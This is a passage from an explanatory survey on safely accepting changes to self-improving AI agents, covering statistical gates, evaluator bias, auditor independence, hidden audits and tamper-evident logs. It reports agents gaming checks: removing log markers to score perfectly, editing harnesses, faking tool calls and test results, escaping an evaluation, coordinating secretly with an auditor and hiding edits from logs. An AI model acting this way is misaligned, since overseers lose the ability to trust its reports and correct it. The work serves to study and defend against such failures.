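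Such control also blocks real improvements. In another simulation, a change counted as a real improvement only if it helped in two test environments. Guo's best gate made no false adoptions in 5,000 runs, but it accepted only 25% of the real improvements it was offered. A simple rule based on average scores in both environments accepted 87% of them, and about 3% of its adoptions were false. The simple rule also finished with a higher score in the environment reserved for auditing (0.705 against 0.657), so in this simulation the occasional false adoption did less harm than the missed improvements.

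### When strict rules accept nothing

Hu and Tang found a similar trade-off with real language models. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each condition eight times. They compared keep-if-better with other rules, including McNemar's test, which counts the items on which two versions' results differ and requires the split between the versions to be significant at the 5% level. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the gains on held-out items, in percentage points, when the rules used 16 test items.

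| Task and model size | Keep-if-better: real gain | Accepted changes (harmful) | McNemar: real gain | Accepted changes (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | +13.7 | 22 (4) | +6.3 | 2 (0) |
| TREC, 7 billion | +14.0 | 19 (3) | +1.8 | 1 (0) |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 12 (5) | 0.0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | 16 (7) | 0.0 | 0 |

The strict rule accepted nothing in 16 runs on Banking77 and GSM8K and lost little by doing so. On TREC, it missed most of the available gain. With 16 items, McNemar's test requires at least five wins and no losses, but a 14-point improvement produces only about two extra correct answers. The betting test from *PACE* would require at least eight more wins than losses.

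Hu and Tang tried that betting test only on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the average betting decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 items, both rules raised it by about half a point. The betting test prevented harm with only 16 items, but it found almost no improvements.

A larger test set helped more than a stricter rule. On TREC with the smaller model, keep-if-better gained 24.2 points when it used 256 test items and 13.7 when it used 16. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference. Two rules more elaborate than keep-if-better also failed to beat it over whole runs. One used a pilot study to estimate how often proposals help, and the other chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the rest.

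These results depend heavily on the starting point. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved on it, so a rule that accepted almost anything did well at first. Later rewrites improved on the current instruction only 4% to 39% of the time, depending on the model and task.

When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction, the apparent gains under keep-if-better with 16 items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang did not run the strict rules from that starting point. A support agent that already handles most tickets well is probably closer to the competent start, so the shop has less to gain from a loose rule than the TREC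 results suggest.

Whatever rule the shop uses, it should not report progress from the same scores it used to select the changes. In the main runs that used the keep-if-better rule with 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. Hu and Tang suggest scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop has never used. That took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of a run's budget, and removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so it could not confirm a small gain.

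### An evaluator that favours the candidate

All these tests assume that the evaluator marks each ticket correctly. A language model that judges replies may prefer long and confident ones. If a new instruction makes the agent wordier, such a judge will consistently favour the candidate, and a larger sample will make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

Lonkar corrects for this in a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution. It compares the everyday evaluator with a trusted reference procedure, such as two staff members who must agree on how a ticket should have ended. The evaluator's optimism about a candidate is the gain it measures minus the gain the reference measures. If the evaluator's gain is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the reference's is 0.25, the optimism is 0.15. The true gain, as the reference defines it, is the evaluator's gain minus the optimism.

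The gate knows both quantities only from samples, so it makes a cautious estimate of each. It runs *n* test cases, on which the evaluator finds an average gain of *d̄*, and *m* separate calibration cases, on which the average optimism is *w̄*. The lower bound on the true gain is

*L* = (*d̄* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*)) − (*w̄* + √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*))

The first bracketed part is a low estimate of the evaluator's gain, and the probability that this estimate is too high is at most *e*. The second is a high estimate of the optimism, and the probability that this estimate is too low is at most *c*. Both margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent, bounded values can differ from its expectation. The calibration term contains an 8 instead of a 2 because the difference between two gains can range from −2 to 2, which is twice the range of a single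 gain.

Lonkar then divides the total error budget α over all proposals. For proposal number *j* and *R* measures, each estimate receives

*e* = *c* = 3α / (π²*j*²*R*)

Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares for the evaluator add up to α/2 over all measures and an endless run of proposals, and so do those for calibration. With α = 0.05, the chance that even one lower bound in the whole run is too high is at most 5%. The gate accepts a candidate if *L* reaches the pass mark on at least one target measure and stays above the permitted loss on every protected measure.

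The required samples are large. Suppose the shop uses two measures and α = 0.05, and wants to be nearly certain of accepting a change whose true gain is 0.2 above the pass mark. If it divides that margin evenly between test and calibration error, each measure needs:

| | Test cases | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | about 3,900 | about 15,600 |
| Tenth proposal | about 7,600 | about 30,400 |

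With the numbers for the first proposal, each square root in the formula equals 0.05. An evaluator's gain of 0.40 and an optimism of 0.15 then give *L* = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, which is above a pass mark of 0.05. The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of proposals but quickly as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin to 0.1 would quadruple every figure in the table.

A shop with 300 refund disputes a month would need more than five years to collect the 19,500 cases for its first proposal, even if the same tickets served both measures. It would also need a reference judgment on all 15,600 calibration cases. If staff judged the test cases directly, the same method would need only about 840 cases, because there would be no optimism to estimate. Under these worst-case bounds, the cheap evaluator saves no staff time. It could save some if the two evaluators rarely disagreed and the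 gate used a bound that accounts for this, or if one calibration could serve many proposals. Lonkar warns that a shared calibration needs its own justification, because a new candidate may answer in a different style and so change the judge's bias.

The evidence that calibration works comes from a simulation with no real agents. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be an improvement of 0.25 or a loss of 0.10. When the evaluator's optimism was 0.25, the harmful candidates appeared to gain 0.15, which was above the pass mark of 0.05. A gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the gate probably failed in every campaign that had one. The calibrated gate accepted no harmful candidates.

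At an optimism of 0.10, harmful candidates appeared to produce no gain, and neither gate accepted any of them. Calibration mattered only when the bias was large enough to make a loss look like a gain.

Calibration also blocked some good changes. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases, the calibrated gate accepted 53%, 76% and 66% of the real improvements at optimism levels of 0, 0.10 and 0.25. The gate without calibration accepted all of them. With 20,000 cases of each kind, the calibrated gate accepted all of them too. The variation among the three lower rates is odd, because calibration subtracts the optimism, so the rate should hardly depend on it. Lonkar does not explain the variation.

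The correction fails if the calibration cases differ from the test cases. In another simulation, the evaluator's optimism was 0.25 on the test cases but 0.05 on the calibration cases. The calibrated gate then accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns. The shop could make this mistake by calibrating on short, simple tickets and testing on long disputes, where a bias toward wordy replies would inflate the judge's scores more.

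### When the reference changes

When an organisation replaces its reference configuration, Lonkar's bridge tests limit the total decline in a protected skill to the sum of the permitted losses. The limit comes from writing the change since the original reference as a sum of steps. Let *Q* be the score on one protected skill, *A*₀ the original reference, *A*₁ and *A*₂ its replacements, and *A* the agent now in force:

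*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) = [*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₂)] + [*Q*(*A*₂) − *Q*(*A*₁)] + [*Q*(*A*₁) − *Q*(*A*₀)]

The ordinary test keeps the first bracket above −ε, and the bridge tests keep the other two above −ρ₂ and −ρ₁, where ε, ρ₂ and ρ₁ are the losses allowed at each step. Adding these three bounds gives the limit, however many changes the gate accepted in between. Each bridge test uses up a proposal number *j* and its share of the error budget, and the numbering never restarts, even after a rollback.

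Enforcing a tight limit takes many cases. Suppose a new reference is exactly as good as the old one on a protected skill and the shop allows a loss of 0.02. The margin is then only 0.02, and even as the first test of the run, the bridge test would need about 390,000 test cases and 1.6 million calibration cases to be nearly sure of passing. Allowing a loss of 0.10 would reduce these numbers to about 15,600 and 62,500, but three such replacements would permit a total decline of 0.30. A shop with few tickets would do better to keep its original reference for as long as that reference still runs.

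## What makes an evaluator independent

Lonkar's calibration can correct an evaluator's bias, but only with a reference that does not share that bias. Suppose the shop uses a second copy of the support agent's language model to judge Proposal A. This evaluator has its own instructions, and the agent can't edit it. But if the model tends to misread delivery dates, the agent may write a faulty rule about them and the evaluator may approve it because it misreads them too.

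### Degrees of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, what machinery it shares with the system it audits, and who could have falsified its evidence. Professional codes for auditors instead treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and relationships. The paper's scale was written for audits of AI agents, but it also suits the evaluator in a gate.

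| Grade | Who controls the evaluator | What it shares with the agent | What its evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the agent cannot change but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the agent's owner pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that an outside witness can check for later changes |
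| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with a right of access | No learned component; fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Records from protected hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary needs only one weakness. If the shop hired an outside firm to test Proposal A, control would rise from 0 to 2, but the overall grade would stay at 0 if the firm used the same model and tools and relied on the agent's summaries of its tickets. If a vendor won't disclose which model its evaluator runs on, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow at most a 1 for machinery.

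A person or a simple program does not share the agent's model. The shop could write a short program that compares the date of each damage claim with the courier's delivery date. The program would not have the model's tendencies, but it would repeat any mistake in the courier's data. It would also be wrong if its author had misunderstood the refund policy in the same way as the person who set up the agent.

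A human evaluator can also take responsibility. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that people who sign off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation assigns responsibility to someone. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want a named person to issue the final opinion, even when AI systems do much of the checking.

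### Why more copies of one model add little

Suppose the agent overlooks 10% of the flaws in its proposals, and the evaluator on its own would also overlook 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering for mistakes that are related. With probability γ, something the two share makes both miss a flaw. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that either one misses a flaw is then

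*p* = γ + (1 − γ)*q*

and the chance that the agent and *k* evaluators of the same kind all miss it is

γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ⁺¹

If an evaluator from the agent's own model family misses 10% of flaws (*p* = 0.10) and 90% of those misses have a shared cause, the shared miss rate γ is 0.09, and the independent miss rate *q* among the remaining flaws is about 0.011. Adding one such evaluator then reduces the share of flaws that get through from 10% to 9.01%, and adding a hundred reduces it to 9.00%. Extra copies remove only the independent misses, which account for 1 percentage point of the original 10%.

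The 90% is an assumption, but there is some evidence on models from different developers. A 2026 study by Kohli, which Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, found that nine language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes among *n* judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two judges' mistakes. Nine judges worth two votes imply a ρ of about 0.44. Under the model, an evaluator with that much overlap would catch 51% of the flaws the agent missed, compared with 10% for one from the same family. Another vendor's model would therefore help considerably, though it would still share many of the agent's mistakes. Kohli's judges scored pieces of text, and the figure may differ for proposed changes to an agent.

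The model may also be too pessimistic about large panels. It assumes that every evaluator that shares the agent's machinery will miss certain flaws. Flaws might instead vary in difficulty, so that a ninth evaluator occasionally catches what eight others missed. For Kohli's panel, both assumptions fit the correlation between pairs of judges, but the share of flaws that nine judges all miss is 4.6% under the first and 0.9% under the second. Researchers would need to test panels of at least three judges to tell which assumption is more accurate.

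Independent development doesn't remove all shared mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

### An audit that can find nothing

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent that checks a company's purchases. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. For each fault that the agent has missed, the chance that an audit finds and reports it is a product of three factors:

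(chance of reporting a finding) × (chance of catching the fault) × (1 if the evidence could reveal it, 0 if not)

| Audit | Grades for control, machinery, evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
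| Regulator's auditor, separate machinery, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, separate machinery, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed records | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

The first row shows an ordinary internal audit by a second agent. The second agent catches 9.9% of what the first agent missed. The team reports 60% of those catches, or 5.9% of what the first agent missed.

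The two zeros in that row have a different cause. Someone with access to the provider's logs can change an entry without leaving a trace, so the auditor reads a consistent but false record. Under the model's assumptions, secret coordination also leaves no evidence in such logs. An adversary who can choose among the four faults will choose one of these two, and the audit will find nothing. The regulator's auditor in the third row has the same two zeros despite top grades for control and machinery.

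Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of the values in the model themselves and did not test it on a real agent. Across the values they consider plausible, the 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros don't depend on those values, but they depend on the assumption about what ordinary logs can show. The model also ignores false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

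A single overall grade can also mislead. The internal team with separate machinery has a grade of 1 but does better in the worst case than the outside firm in the last row, which has a grade of 2. Similarly, the shop might gain more by changing the evaluator's model and protecting its ticket records than by paying an outside firm to run the same model on the same summaries.

### When the agent can edit the measurements

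An evaluator's evidence is weakest when the agent can change the software that produces that evidence. "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" (2025) describes an attempt to stop a coding agent that rewrites its own code from claiming it had used tools when it hadn't. A separate check used markers in the agent's log to detect these false claims. One version of the agent removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Making the checker read-only would not have prevented this, because the agent's edit changed the checker's input.

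Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar edits in the published records of five systems. They classify each edit by where it acts and what it violates. It can act on how the system runs a version, evaluates it, selects among versions, records results or passes material to later rounds. It counts as tampering if it violates one of seven requirements:

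- a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it
- a record matches what happened
- a calculation or decision follows its procedure
- an action stays within its permissions
- protected files keep their required contents
- each result carries the correct version and source
- nothing required is missing

In one example, most of a large change to the harness is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the system saves it. The edit changes how the result is recorded, so the record no longer matches what happened.

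The definition of tampering does not require intent or a higher score. A programming mistake that credits a result to the wrong version counts, so a high rate of tampering does not mean an agent was trying to cheat.

A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, searched each round of edits for tampering:

| System | What its agents edit | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Where findings were concentrated |
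|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running (42%) |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the procedure that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | Files for research tasks | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running (41%) |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

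ScientistOne does not rewrite its own harness, and Wang and colleagues included it as a borderline case. The last column suggests that protecting only the scoring code would still allow many of these edits.

To test Luna's reliability, the researchers had a related model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real changes from three of the systems. Both edits in a pair appeared to have the same purpose, but only one was tampering. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Sol itself found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3% and cost about 30 times as much to run.

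Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, so if a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna's mistakes were independent, it would flag the round 48% of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because Sol designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering and most real edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the tampering, so the percentages in the table could be too high or too low. They are better evidence that tampering occurs in all five systems than of how often it occurs.

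Luna and Sol also belong to the same model family. The matched pairs prevent Luna from using Sol's style to recognise tampering, but they can't test for kinds of tampering that neither model would generate. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. The best agent at the end of a run carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. Tampering may have helped those agents win, or they may have inherited it along with useful code. Either way, a gate that checks only the newest edit would not remove an older one.

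### Tests that the agent writes for itself

An agent that writes its own tests can also mislead a gate without touching any protected software. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, a language model revised both the program and its tests. The researchers compared the score on those tests with the program's results in games that the model never saw, and they call the difference the verifier-deployment gap.

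GPT-5.5's programs passed all of the model's own tests in all five games. But in Pong, the programs lost every point. In Breakout, they scored 7.4, compared with 30.5 for a human player, and in Seaquest they scored 0, less than random play. The programs for Ms. Pac-Man beat random play, with 879 points against 307. The tests may simply have been easy, but a gate that relied on them would have accepted all of these programs.

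A short calculation shows why such a gate struggles. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate sees only evidence from the agent, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between how often any pattern of evidence appears with harmless changes and how often it appears with harmful ones. Suppose 95% of harmless changes and 85% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests. If the gate's only evidence is whether a change passes, TV is 0.10. Accepting every change that passes gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.85. Their sum, 0.90, is the lowest that any rule based on these results can achieve, but evidence from another source could lower it.

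Guo and colleagues propose a solution called SEAL, which lets the agent keep its tests for development but bases acceptance on a hidden audit. SEAL runs the incumbent and the candidate on games the agent can't choose or see, and rejects the candidate if it scores clearly lower than the incumbent. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. The table shows the final Breakout scores, averaged over three runs, under SEAL and three alternatives. The final games were separate from the audit.

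| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's tests | Hidden audit, scores shown to agent | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.2 |

The gate in the second column also kept the old version after a rejection, so SEAL's advantage over it probably comes from the outside evidence. Other remedies, such as letting the agent change its tests only to make them stricter or requiring its programs to beat a trivial baseline, did less well. SEAL had the highest average for every model, with one tie, but the runs varied widely. Doubao's three results under SEAL spanned 52 points.

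SEAL does not guarantee steady improvement, because the small losses it tolerates can add up. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an audit reused for many proposals needs a separate argument that its results remain valid.

A model can still write good tests. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent writes the evaluator for a task before anyone attempts it, so the agent can't adjust the tests to suit a particular attempt. On τ²-bench, the evaluator's agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best other method reached 0.73. The shop could have a model write test tickets for its refund policy, as long as the support agent could not revise them along with Proposal A.

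### Whether to hide the evaluator

In the third column of the Breakout table, where the agent could see the audit scores, five of the six models did worse than under SEAL, which hides them, and one did the same. With only three runs each, this is modest evidence that detailed feedback lets the agent adapt to the audit.

But secrecy also withholds information that could help the agent improve. Several systems that use language models to improve programs, including AdaEvolve, EvoX and CORAL, direct parts of the search to read the evaluator's code (Ai, Liu and colleagues, *Where Autonomy Belongs*, 2026). The code specifies exactly what the task is and how it is scored, but it may also contain the fixed test cases, which would let the search fit the program to them.

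EvoTrias, Ai and colleagues' own system, publishes the objective, the constraints and the meaning of each measure but keeps the evaluator's code private. It tells the agent not to read the code, blocks attempts to do so and, where possible, runs the evaluator as a separate service. Unlike SEAL, it returns a score for each candidate.

One experiment compared hidden and visible evaluators on a signal-processing task. CORAL ran with either one agent or four. Each score is the average of three runs, and higher is better.

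| System | Evaluator's code | Original test cases | New cases of the same kind | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

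The systems scored an average of 0.093 higher on the original cases when they could see the code. The average gain was 0.052 on new cases of the same kind, so the systems learned something useful from the code. On new kinds of signal, the average gain fell to 0.009, and two of the three systems did slightly worse than with hidden code. A gate that used the original cases would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

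The two losses were 0.020 each, small enough to be chance in three runs. Ai and colleagues also tested a geometry problem in which the evaluator scores a single fixed arrangement. Seeing the code changed the score by less than 1%, presumably because the program never had to handle a new case.

The results are stronger evidence for hiding the test cases than for hiding the scoring rule. The shop would want its support agent to know the full refund policy, including how staff judge a late claim, and would keep only the test tickets secret. But secrecy does not make an evaluator independent in other respects. If a hidden evaluator runs on the same model as the agent, the two may make the same mistakes.

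### Whether the evaluator should change

A fixed evaluator gives every candidate the same test, but that test can become too easy or reward the wrong things. Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together.

The system divides the search into periods. Within each period, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents while the system develops possible replacements. At the end of each period, the system tests the current evaluator and its challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores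 from different evaluators are not comparable.

The anchor limits how much worse a new evaluator can be. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the anchor. If the system's estimates of *Q* are never wrong by more than η and it picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

If the shop could measure an evaluator's accuracy to within 3 points, a replacement could be at most 6 points less accurate on the anchor than the old evaluator. This limit does not apply to tickets unlike those in the anchor.

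In the coding experiments, an evolving code reviewer supplemented the benchmark's tests. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with fixed evaluators. Because the reviewer was added to the tests, the comparison doesn't show whether a reviewer that never changed would have helped as much.

For paper writing, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the evolving system's papers and 21.8% of the fixed system's, at a similar search cost. One of the reviewers came from the evolving system, but the lead was about the same without it, at 42.0% to 25.7%. The four reviewers' individual acceptance rates for the evolving system's papers were 2%, 29%, 43% and 81%, so a gate's decision would have depended heavily on which reviewer it used.

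On mathematical proofs, the evolving system's best prover scored 4.33 out of 7 when the system's own grader took part, ahead of the 4.07 scored by a prover that people had designed. Without that grader, the evolving system's prover scored slightly lower than the human-designed one, at 4.03 to 4.08.

A changing evaluator can also correct faults that a fixed one would keep. One reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The evolving system collected AI-written papers that its earlier reviewers had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, less often than the fixed system's lenient reviewer did.

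The evolving reviewer has little independence of machinery on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. In the DeepSWE experiment, it ran on the same model as the coding agent, and 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the two shared. Iacob and colleagues regard the sharing as an advantage because one edit can improve both, but an edit can also give both the same fault. The benchmark's tests could catch such a fault in coding, but only the anchor could catch it in papers. The anchor contains human decisions about past papers, not about what the agent writes next.

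## Records the agent cannot rewrite unnoticed

Three months after an independent evaluator accepts Proposal A, the new rule on damage reports, several customers complain that the shop refused them unfairly. The owner wants to know which tickets the evaluator tested and why it accepted the change. She can't trust the answer if the support agent, or anyone else, could have edited the results without leaving a trace.

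### What the evaluator should write down

For each decision, the evaluator needs to record:

- the hashes of the candidate and the incumbent, so that nobody can later attach the result to a different version
- the tickets it tested, with the result of every run
- its own version, including any language model, judging instructions and pass marks it used
- the decision (accept, reject or inconclusive) and the condition that settled it

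*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes a similar record for every skill an agent adds to its library. The record contains test results, hashes of the files involved, and the identity and version of the verifier. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, goes further by requiring the record to contain everything needed to repeat the decision without outside data. If the evaluator saved each ticket's result and the pass marks, anyone could reapply the rule to Proposal A and get the same verdict, even though rerunning the tickets might give slightly different results.

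Rejections belong in the record too, because some statistical rules depend on the number of earlier proposals. Under Guo's error budget, for example, deleting nine rejections would let the tenth proposal pass with about a hundredth of the required evidence.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the hash of entry *i* is

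*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is the content of the entry, and ‖ joins two values end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, traces the method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. In 1991 they proposed linking the time stamps of digital documents so that even the service issuing the stamps could not backdate one.

The chain for Proposal A might have three entries. The hashes in the table are invented and have only four characters, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

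| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate c81e frozen for comparison with incumbent 7a02 | 0000 | 5d3b |
| 2 | Evaluator 2.3 ran both versions on 100 tickets; candidate fixed 31 of 40 failures and spoiled 1 of 60 protected cases | 5d3b | e906 |
| 3 | Accepted, because at most 2 protected cases may get worse | e906 | 14fa |

Suppose someone later changes "spoiled 1" in entry 2 to "spoiled 0". The owner checks the chain by recomputing every hash from the contents. Entry 1 still gives 5d3b, but entry 2 now gives 77c4 instead of e906, so the check fails there.

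The forger could store 77c4 as the new hash of entry 2, but the check would then fail at entry 3, which still has e906 as its previous hash. Replacing e906 with 77c4 there would change the hash of entry 3 from 14fa to b2d0. If the forger stored b2d0 as well, the check would pass, and only someone who had kept the original 14fa could detect the change. Deleting entry 3 would also go unnoticed, because the first two entries form a valid shorter chain.

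*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, uses a chain of this kind with numbered entries. Its check reports where the chain first breaks and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or altered content. The chain has the same weakness, since someone who can rewrite the whole table can produce a chain that passes the check.

### Merkle trees, signatures and outside anchors

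A chain is also slow to check. To prove to an auditor who has only the latest hash that an old entry belongs to the chain, the shop would have to supply every later entry. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs until one, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

root = *H*(*H*(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ *H*(*c* ‖ *d*))

An auditor who has the root and wants to check the third entry needs only that entry, *d* and *H*(*a* ‖ *b*). She can compute *c* from the entry, combine it with the two hashes and compare the result with the root. Checking one entry in a log of a million would require about 20 hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, which may contain customers' details.

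In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used a history tree to check a log whose keeper might be dishonest. The tree gives short proofs that an entry is in the log and that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version. According to *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, a public record of website certificates, later applied the same pattern across the internet.

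A digital signature limits who can write entries that pass the check. The evaluator signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An agent without the private key could rewrite the whole chain but could not sign the new final hash. The evaluator, or anyone else with the key, could still rewrite the chain and sign the result.

Outside anchoring protects against the key holder by giving the latest hash or root to someone who can't be made to change it quietly. The shop's owner could email the latest hash to her accountant every Friday. If the evaluator's operator rewrote an old entry the following month, the new chain would not match the accountant's copy. Larger systems use time-stamping services, public logs or storage that blocks overwriting. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors the roots of its trees on a blockchain. *A Black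 Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log doesn't provide this protection if the operator also runs the log.

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the shop made it. With weekly emails, the operator could still rewrite Monday's decision unnoticed on Thursday if no email had gone out in between. More frequent anchoring shortens the time in which an entry can be rewritten but takes more work.

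All these methods make a record tamper-evident, so a later check will reveal a change, but not tamper-proof. Someone with access to the disk can still alter or delete the whole log, and the accountant's copy of the hash would prove the loss without restoring the entries. The shop therefore also needs access controls and a backup elsewhere. Someone must also run the check. If the installer verifies the record before each installation and stops when the check fails, it can catch a forged acceptance before the change takes effect.

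### What an intact chain leaves open

A log entry can be false when it is written. *Nidus* (2026), which presents a system for checking the work of coding agents, describes an agent that submitted "passed" as the test result for features it had never tested. A hash chain would have preserved that false result. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an example from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent review published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

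Missing entries are harder to find than altered ones. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that protecting a party's own records, however well, cannot show that they are complete. Applied to the shop, the proof compares two possible histories. In the first, every change to the agent's configuration passed through the gate. In the second, the agent also edited its prompt directly once and left that edit out of its log. The log is the same in both, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer. Either verdict, that every change passed or that one bypassed the gate, would be wrong in one of the histories, so a sound rule can only answer that the log doesn't settle the question. Signatures, chains and anchors make no difference, because an edit that never entered the log alters none of them.

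An independent record can settle whether every configuration change passed the evaluator. If the hosting company logs every write to the live configuration, the owner can compare that log with the evaluator's approvals. A single write with no matching approval would refute the claim that every change passed, if the approval log is complete for that period. The owner can confirm the claim only if the hosting log covers every possible way of writing to the configuration. If part of the approval log is lost, Zhao and colleagues would call the affected changes undecided instead of counting them as violations.

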